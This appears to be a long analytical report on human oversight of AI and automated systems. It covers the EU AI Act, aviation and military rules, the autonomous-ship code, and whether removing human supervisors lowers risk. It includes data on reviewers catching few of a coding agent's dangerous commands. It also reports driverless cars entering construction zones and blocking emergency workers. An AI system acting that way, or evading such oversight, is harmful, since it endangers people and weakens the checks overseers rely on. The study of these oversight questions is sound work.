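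The Act is stricter about systems that identify people at a distance, for example by matching faces in a crowd. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. How much the second person adds depends on how independent the two checks are. Requiring separate checks helps, but two people who look at the same blurred image may well make the same mistake. Suppose each person, working alone, would wrongly confirm one false match in ten. If the checks were independent, both would confirm one in 100. Under THERP's equation for high dependence, the second person would confirm 55% of the false matches that the first had confirmed, so 5.5 in 100 would get through.

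The rule also has a large exception for policing, migration, border control and asylum, where EU or national law can lift the requirement if lawmakers consider it disproportionate. A false match in these fields can lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry.

#### The postponement and the missing standards

These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them through the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July 2026 (Cooley, *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*). They now apply from 2 December 2027 for systems under Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for those under Annex I (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 14*). FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, says the EU delayed them so that technical standards, guidelines and national authorities would be in place before enforcement begins.

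The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are drafting the standards, including one on logging, transparency and human oversight. Providers will not have to follow it, but once the Commission accepts the standard and publishes a reference to it, those that do will be legally presumed to comply with the requirements it covers. The standard could therefore matter more in practice than the brief wording of Article 14. If it calls for trials with representative users, providers will have a strong reason to run them, but if a checklist of interface features is enough, many will do nothing more.

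National authorities have also issued advice, such as the *Human oversight guideline* from AESIA, the Spanish AI agency, but it does not create the same presumption. The delay is defensible if it produces a standard with real tests, but it makes job applicants wait 16 months longer for the Act's protection.

### EASA's levels of AI

Article 14 of the AI Act does not apply directly to aircraft. EU lawmakers must instead take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when they write aviation rules, which leaves much of the detail to EASA. EASA classifies AI by how the person and the machine divide the work and the authority. The right-hand column applies EASA's six categories to the AI that helps an air traffic controller with landing orders.

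| Level | What the AI does | Landing-order example |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | Gathers or analyses information | Highlights two aircraft that may come too close |
| 1B | Supports a decision | Recommends a landing order |
| 2A | Carries out what the person directs | Sends speed instructions for the order the controller chose |
| 2B | Decides and acts under supervision | Changes the order itself while the controller watches and can step in |
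| 3A | Decides and acts, and alerts a person when necessary | Runs the sequence and calls a controller if it cannot resolve a conflict |
| 3B | Decides and acts without supervision | Runs the sequence alone |

EASA's 2024 guidance on level 1 and 2 machine learning asks applicants to identify the system's users and their roles, responsibilities and expected expertise. It also asks applicants to provide explanations that users can understand in the time available.

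The guidance is not law. In November 2025, EASA proposed its first detailed specifications for trustworthy AI and opened them to consultation until February 2026. It planned a second proposal to apply this general framework to particular parts of aviation. Neither proposal is binding until EASA or the EU adopts it.

The agency's older rule for cockpits is in some ways more demanding. Under its certification specifications for large aeroplanes, a manufacturer must show that trained crew members can safely perform all the tasks that their equipment involves. It must consider each item both alone and in combination with the others. The evidence this rule requires is close to what Boeing lacked for MCAS, although its value depends on the quality of the manufacturer's tests.

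### Military rules

The AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes, so armed forces rely largely on their own policies and the law of war.

#### The United States

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) sets US policy on autonomous weapons. It requires designers to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve each target. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. The commander may exercise judgment earlier, by deciding where, when and against what kind of target to use the weapon.

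NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes a statement that, under the directive, a human operator "has always been in the loop". That phrase usually means that a person approves each action, but the directive does not require this. When the department issued the current version, an official told Breaking Defense that it set requirements but did not prohibit any particular weapon.

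The directive does require evidence. Developers have to test the weapon in realistic conditions, including against an enemy that adapts. The armed services have to establish training and procedures. The interface must be easy for trained operators to understand, show the system's status, and give clear procedures for switching functions on and off. Senior officials review many autonomous weapons before development and again before use in the field. The directive requires more than a person's presence, but it sets no minimum for how often operators must notice that the weapon has chosen the wrong target.

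Garamone (2023) reports in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* that commanders and operators must use these weapons with appropriate care and in accordance with the law of war. The Department of Defense directive binds the department's own organisations, but it is not a statute, and the department can rewrite it.

According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update to the 2023 text within 90 days and a review every year after that. The update was still pending when Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* discussed it in July. The deadline passed on 3 September, and it is unclear whether the department has replaced the text.

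CSIS wants the update to treat the whole "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system. The false report about the Chinese ship is a good reason for a change like this. The analyst used a chatbot to produce intelligence, not to operate a weapon, so the directive's tests and reviews would probably not have applied.

#### The United Kingdom

The British Ministry of Defence published the first part of its AI rules, JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, in November 2024. The rules cover AI across defence, including office software and logistics as well as weapons, so they could apply to a tool like that chatbot.

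The ministry's ethical principles require teams to establish clearly which people are responsible for an AI system and how they will control it throughout its life. The people concerned also need an appropriate understanding of the system, and designers have to build in ways for them to gain it. Defence organisations appoint a senior officer for responsible AI, and project teams have to assess and record ethical risks.

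JSP 936 is internal policy, so it binds the ministry's staff directly and suppliers only through their contracts. It requires a fuller account of the human's part than a rule that someone must be "in the loop" would. However, the project team largely decides what counts as "appropriate" understanding. It could test operators by showing them a faulty output and asking what they would do, or it could accept a signed training record, which is weaker evidence. British military equipment generally also needs a safety case, and a reviewer of that case can challenge a team's decision to accept the training record.

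### The code for autonomous ships

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, adopted its first safety code for autonomous ships in May 2026. The *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* (2026) covers ships that operate by themselves or under remote control, and the onshore centres that control them. The code applies to cargo ships of 500 gross tonnage or more, according to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code* (2026).

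Governments settled the human's part late in the IMO negotiations on autonomous ships. In June 2025 they finalised 18 chapters, leaving mainly the one on the human element unfinished, according to MarineLink's *Autonomous Ships Must Have Search and Rescue Capabilities* (2025). gCaptain lists the legal role of the ship's master and the responsibilities of remote operators among the issues unresolved during IMO's review.

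The finished Code gives every ship a human master, who is responsible for it at all times and must have the means to intervene. The master may be on shore unless there are people on board. Several masters may take turns during a voyage, but only one may be responsible for the ship at any moment. The chapter on manning does not say how many ships one master may be responsible for at once, so a master could still be responsible for more ships than they can attend to.

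#### What remote operators have to show

Under the Code, remote operators need qualifications at least equal to the international standard for seafarers, plus training in remote operation. They must also demonstrate that they can perform their assigned functions. Before certification, they should take an active part in validating the system in realistic scenarios.

Under the Code, if a centre approved to control one ship wants to add a second, the authorities may need to review the assumptions behind the approval. A centre with several ships needs a staffing document for each ship and an approved plan for sharing the work.

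Its rules for transferring control would help with the ship approaching its berth. Only one location may control the ship at a time, both the ship and the centre must clearly show which one it is, and the transfer must not cause a loss of control. A design in which the automation stopped controlling the engines before the operator was ready would break the last rule.

Other provisions of the Code state what people should be able to do but not how to prove that they can. Operators should "always be able and prepared" to take over autonomous functions without risk to the outcome, but no one can guarantee this of a person who has watched a quiet screen for six hours. The Code also calls for "ample time" to understand the situation before taking control, but doesn't say how much time is enough or how to determine it. A shipping company could do both by running takeover trials late in a watch.

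The Code requires a risk assessment and refers to STPA and RBAT as possible methods, but the German comparison marks RBAT as not covering hazards that come from the operator.

#### A voluntary trial period

The Code took effect on 1 July 2026 but is not mandatory, and nearly all its provisions use "should". IMO expects to adopt a mandatory version by July 2030, which would enter into force in January 2032, according to its *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026). Governments will first collect experience with the voluntary version, under a framework that IMO planned to work on in December 2026.

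The data that governments collect will affect how strict later rules can be about people. There will be too few accidents to learn much from, but governments could ask companies to report takeover times, late responses and successful rescues by remote operators. They could then replace "ample time" with a requirement that an inspector can check.

### Do oversight rules make bad systems look safe?

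In a 2022 paper, Ben Green examined 41 policies that prescribed human oversight of government algorithms and argued that people are generally unable to do what these policies expect of them. The policies can therefore do harm, because they make a faulty algorithm seem acceptable without fixing it. An agency that might have had to withdraw the algorithm can keep it by adding a reviewer, who may then take the blame for the algorithm's mistakes.

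Others have made the same complaint about the AI Act. An expert quoted in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* objects that too many people treat human oversight as a cure-all and stop worrying about the AI once a human is checking it. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, goes further, arguing that there is no evidence oversight works.

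That last claim is too strong, because people do catch some errors, as the physicians in the dermatology experiment did. But Green's criticism does not depend on people failing every time. If a regulator approves a system on the assumption that a reviewer will stop most dangerous actions, and the reviewer stops 14% of them, as Anthropic's testers did, the regulator's assumption is wrong. The public may also be worse off than with no reviewer if the regulator accepted a less reliable machine because there was one.

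Defenders of oversight duties can reply that the duties at least let inspectors examine the human's working conditions. Suppose a recruiter has to review 400 ranked applications in an eight-hour day, which leaves 72 seconds for each if the recruiter takes no breaks. If the law requires the employer to give the recruiter adequate support and keep the system's logs, an inspector can discover this pace and object to it. Without such duties, the employer might have no named reviewer, no records and no obligation to answer the inspector's questions.

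This is a good reason to keep the duties, but it holds only if inspectors examine the work itself. An inspector who asks only for a name and a training certificate will approve the recruiter who has 72 seconds per application. Even a person with generous working conditions may be unable to spot the machine's errors, since the relevant information may not be on the screen.

Green's proposal would close much of this gap. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using it, give empirical evidence that the proposed oversight works, and let the public review both. Trials with planted errors could supply that evidence for many systems, though their cost is easier to justify for a medical AI than for a tool that sorts office post. If people miss most of the dangerous errors in these trials, the regulator should not let the developer count those people as a safeguard, whatever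 their job titles or training.

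## Whether removing the human lowers the risk

If tests show that human supervisors miss most of a machine's errors, a developer may ask whether to keep the supervisors at all. The strongest case for removing them is that they can add more mistakes than they catch, for example by overruling the machine when it is right, and that this becomes more likely as the machine improves.

### The break-even condition

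As before, *p* is the machine's error rate and *q* is the share of its errors that the person misses. Let *r* be the harmful intervention rate, the share of the machine's correct outputs that the person turns into wrong ones.

Without a person, a share *p* of cases ends in error. With a person, the missed errors remain (*p* × *q*), and harmful interventions add (1 − *p*) × *r*. The person lowers the total only if

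*pq* + (1 − *p*)*r* < *p*

which is the same as

*r* < *p*(1 − *q*) ÷ (1 − *p*)

The table gives the limit on *r* for a person who catches half of the machine's errors (*q* = 0.5).

| Machine error rate *p* | Limit on *r* | Harmful interventions allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.056 | 1 in 18 correct outputs |
| 0.01 | 0.005 | 1 in 200 |
| 0.001 | 0.0005 | 1 in 2,000 |
| 0.00001 | 0.000005 | 1 in 200,000 |

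A better machine therefore needs a more careful supervisor, because it leaves fewer errors to catch and more correct outputs to spoil. Better error detection helps little, since catching every error instead of half would only double the number of harmful interventions the supervisor could make. The last limit in the table is also very hard to verify, because people would have to handle about 600,000 correct outputs without spoiling one to show with 95% confidence that they meet it.

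The condition counts all mistakes equally, which is often unrealistic. If a missed machine error does *h* times as much harm as a harmful intervention, the limit on *r* is *h* times higher. Anthropic's testers rejected 13.6% of dangerous commands, and users of its coding agent reject about 3% of all requests. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous and every ordinary rejection is needless, human review is worthwhile when a dangerous command does at least 220 times as much harm as a needless rejection. A command that deletes a company's database easily meets that threshold. But the testers caught only six of the 1,053 dangerous commands that Anthropic's checking program would have let through. If that program runs first and people keep rejecting requests at the same rate, the threshold rises to about 5,000 times.

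### AI alone and AI with an expert

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

The result depended heavily on whether the person or the AI was better alone. When people were better, the pair beat both, by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, the pair did 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI alone. One group of researchers found both patterns using the same experimental design and an AI that was 73% accurate in both cases. In identifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time and the pairs 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55%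 of the time and the pairs 69%, which was worse than the AI alone.

In more than 95% of the systems, the person made the final decision. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. Showing people an explanation or the AI's confidence made no significant difference on average.

All these experiments appeared between January 2020 and June 2023, so the averages describe older AI systems. The pattern is still worrying for human oversight, because AI has since overtaken people at many more tasks. The review also left out work that a person or an AI cannot do alone, where a pair might be most useful.

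Later medical experiments fit the pattern. In 2025 Daniel McDuff and colleagues at Google published a test with 302 difficult diagnostic cases. Their AI, working alone, included the correct diagnosis in its ten suggestions in 59% of cases, compared with 52% for clinicians who used the same AI and about 34% for clinicians with no help.

The dermatology experiment by Chanda and colleagues allows a fuller calculation. Their counts imply that the AI answered 14 of the 16 questions correctly (87.5%), while the physicians who used it reached 82.6%. The AI was wrong in 92 of the 736 decisions, and the physicians ended with the right answer in 31 of those. They ended with a wrong answer in 67 of the 644 decisions where the AI was right, so *r* is about 0.10, more than twice the break-even limit of 0.048. Because the AI got only two questions wrong, another set of questions could easily give a different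 result. Written questions also leave out what a doctor learns by examining a patient.

*Reliability or ethics* (Söffker and Shyshova, 2025) describes an experiment on recognising objects in traffic and reaches a conclusion that favours the machine. It reports an error rate of 11.3% for the AI alone, lower than for people alone or for either kind of human-machine team. But the AI's figure comes from a standard score for image-recognition software, while the others count wrong decisions, so they are not comparable.

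The counts of individual decisions are more useful. In one arrangement, the AI marked objects first and people could change its marks. Of the marks people changed, 496 ended up right and 386 ended up wrong. Assuming each decision was either right or wrong, the AI's marks were wrong in 23% of the 3,390 decisions, and the final results were wrong in 20%. The share of the AI's correct marks that people made wrong, *r*, was 0.15, below the limit of 0.19, so the people helped.

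Whether the person or the AI judged first also mattered. When people judged first and reconsidered after the AI disagreed, 32% of the final results were wrong. Asking people for their own answer first can reduce over-reliance on AI, but in this experiment it did not produce the better-performing team.

### Driverless cars and human drivers

Waymo publishes the most extensive figures on what happens without a person at the controls. Its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a driver by the end of June 2026. The company reports that, per mile, they were in 82% fewer crashes with injuries than average drivers in the same cities, 95% fewer with serious or fatal injuries, and 93% fewer that injured pedestrians.

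The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research body, independently examined earlier data. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covers about 50 million driverless miles up to the end of 2024 and reports a crash rate 68% below that of human drivers. The rate was 76% lower in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco, and it was 4% higher in Austin, where the cars had driven few miles.

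Companies have to report many minor crashes that a private driver would not report to the police. To make the comparison fair, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, read the description of each incident and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it, which they acknowledge is subjective. The mileage figures come from Waymo itself, because no federal rule requires companies to disclose them.

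There is strong evidence that Waymo's cars crash less than the average driver on city streets. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) points out that driverless cars often travel empty, so fewer people are inside to be hurt. Waymo answers this well by noting that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board, and that crashes in which any vehicle's airbag deployed also fell by 82%.

That comparison is with average drivers, who are sometimes drunk, drowsy or looking at a phone, so it does not show whether a supervisor would make the same cars even safer. To measure the effect of removing a supervisor, researchers would have to compare the same cars with and without an attentive one. In the IIHS study, 25 of the 89 Waymo crashes that a person would have reported happened under human supervision, but the study lacks the supervised mileage needed to calculate a crash rate.

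The figures also come from a system that still includes people. Remote agents answer queries from the cars, sometimes wrongly, as in the Austin school bus case.

There are too few data on deaths to draw a conclusion. Waymo says it has not driven far enough to test for a difference in fatal crashes. Even if a fleet drove 271 million miles without a fatal crash, that record would rule out only rates above about 1.1 per 100 million miles. The US average is a little over one death per 100 million miles, so the record would barely show an improvement.

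#### Freeways and emergency scenes

The published comparisons also exclude freeways, where, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer, human drivers have 22% of their police-reported crashes. On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. The department found "an imminent hazard to public safety" after cars repeatedly drove into active construction zones (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). A video also showed one trying to pass police who were holding back traffic. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*).

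According to Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026), Waymo recalled nearly 3,900 cars in June because they might enter a closed freeway construction zone and keep driving. In July the head of the US road safety regulator warned the industry about a "clear pattern" of driverless vehicles interfering with emergency workers, including by blocking ambulances.

A driverless car can delay an ambulance without touching another vehicle, and the crash rate doesn't include that harm. Human drivers block ambulances too, and without a comparable count for them, it is unclear whether driverless cars do it more often. Still, most drivers understand a police officer's raised hand, and a supervisor in the car could probably have prevented several of these incidents.

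### Emergencies that nobody planned for

The best argument for keeping a person is that people can sometimes handle events that designers did not foresee. Engineers can foresee construction zones and teach a car to avoid them, but the designers of the DC-10 considered the loss of all three hydraulic systems practically impossible, so pilots had no procedure for it. In July 1989 the tail engine of a United Airlines DC-10 broke apart and disabled all three, which left the pilots unable to move the control surfaces. The crew steered by varying the thrust of the two remaining engines, and 184 of the 296 people on board survived the crash landing.

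Engineers learned from that flight, and in 1995 NASA landed an MD-11, a similar airliner, with software that steered by engine thrust alone. Machines can handle many kinds of emergency once engineers know about them, so people are most valuable the first time one happens.

Such events are a substantial part of what pilots deal with. In the study of rescued flights that Neogi and colleagues cite, about a quarter of the rescues (45% of 55%) involved a malfunction with no written instructions. But the study covers only successful rescues, so it cannot show how often crews in the same position fail.

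Neogi and colleagues conclude that new kinds of aircraft will rely on people for this kind of recovery for the foreseeable future. They also warn against assigning tasks based only on whether the human or the machine does them better, because automating a routine task can take away something people need in an emergency. For example, a pilot who no longer manages the fuel may be slower to notice a leak.

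AI may reduce people's advantage in handling unforeseen situations. Current models can reason about situations outside their instructions far better than the fixed software in most aircraft. Developers who rely on that ability would have to test it in emergencies that the model's training didn't cover and its designers didn't foresee, just as they should test a pilot's ingenuity if they rely on that.

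#### Why accident records undercount rescues

Investigators study accidents closely, but a malfunction that the crew handles well may leave only a line in a maintenance log. In 2019 Jon Holbrook and colleagues at NASA estimated how many such events go unnoticed. They used an earlier finding that pilots manage an aircraft malfunction on about 20% of normal flights. Airlines around the world made about 244 million flights over the ten years they studied, so pilots would have managed about 49 million malfunctions. There were 388 accidents in the same period. If human error played a part in 80% of them, pilots managed roughly 157,000 malfunctions for every accident that involved human error.

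That ratio overstates the value of pilots, because many of the malfunctions were minor and the aircraft would have landed safely anyway, and automation could have handled others. But the estimate still shows that counting only the accidents is misleading.

Suppose an airline's fleet has 1,000 dangerous malfunctions over several years. Its crews recover from 990 and fail in ten, and they cause another 20 accidents through their own mistakes. Removing the crews would prevent those 20 accidents, but the machine would then have to handle all 1,000 malfunctions without them. The fleet would become safer only if the machine handled more than 970. The airline might still conclude that removing the crews would eliminate all 30 accidents, because investigators would find a human failure in each one.

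Accident records also omit human mistakes that cause no accident, such as when a pilot sets the wrong altitude and corrects it a minute later. An airline needs data from ordinary flights to compare how often crews create problems with how often they solve them.

### Rare catastrophes

Measured error rates come mostly from common cases, while much of the total harm may come from a few rare disasters. For example, a ferry with a crew might have ten minor injuries a year. Without a crew, it might have only two, but also a one-in-50 chance each year that a software fault sinks it and kills all 400 people on board. There would be a 90% chance that it ran for five years without sinking, and the owner could then truthfully report 80% fewer injuries. Over the long run, though, sinkings would kill an average of eight people a year.

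Rare events can also be a reason to remove the person. In March 2015 the co-pilot of a Germanwings airliner locked the captain out of the cockpit and deliberately flew into a mountain, killing all 150 people on board. An aircraft that no one on board could override would have prevented this, but it would also have left the DC-10's passengers without a crew who could improvise. An average error rate cannot show which risk is greater, because neither event is likely to appear in the data used to calculate it.

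An assessor therefore has to examine the worst cases separately from the average error rate, by searching for hazards, staging unfamiliar emergencies and asking what would stop each one if nobody were there. If nothing would, a low average is a poor reason to remove the person.

### Facts that decide the question

Most operations have features that favour each side. The table lists those that matter most.

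| Question about the operation | Favours removing the person | Favours keeping the person |
|---|---|---|
| What happens when people change the machine's output? | They spoil more than they correct | They correct more than they spoil |
| What can the person see? | Only what the machine displays | Independent evidence of a fault |
| How fast does an error cause harm? | Within seconds | Slowly enough for a person to act |
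| Can the machine make itself safe? | Yes, by stopping or shutting down | No, someone has to keep control |
| How predictable are the surroundings? | Closed and well understood | Open, with events nobody has listed |
| What does a needless intervention cost? | As much as a missed error | A short delay |

An airport shuttle train on a fenced track fits the middle column almost perfectly. It meets few surprises and can stop when something goes wrong, so a driver would add little and could make mistakes. A passenger airliner fits the right-hand column better because it has to keep flying after a failure and its crew usually has some time to think.

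A driverless taxi falls between the two. It can usually stop safely on a quiet street, but stopping elsewhere can be dangerous. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* examines crashes in which the car might have been at fault, and in all but one it had stopped in the wrong place or for too long. It also mentions a passenger in Miami whose car braked abruptly at the edge of its service area and blocked the ramp to a highway. A developer's claim that a machine fails safely therefore holds only in places where it is safe to stop.

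Designers can also keep the person and reduce *r* by limiting what the person may change. For example, a supervisor might be free to stop a machine but need a second person's agreement to make it do something riskier than it proposed. They can also divide the work in advance, so that the machine decides the cases it handles better and people decide the rest. Vaccaro and colleagues found only three experiments that tried this. On average, the human-machine pairs did better than either the person or the machine alone, but the gain was not statistically significant.

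Where the evidence conflicts, a developer can remove people gradually and measure the effect. For example, before driverless cars return to California's freeways, Waymo could run the same software there with trained supervisors and publish the miles driven, the interventions and whether each intervention was needed. It could then replay the interventions in simulation to estimate how many crashes the supervisors prevented and how many they nearly caused.
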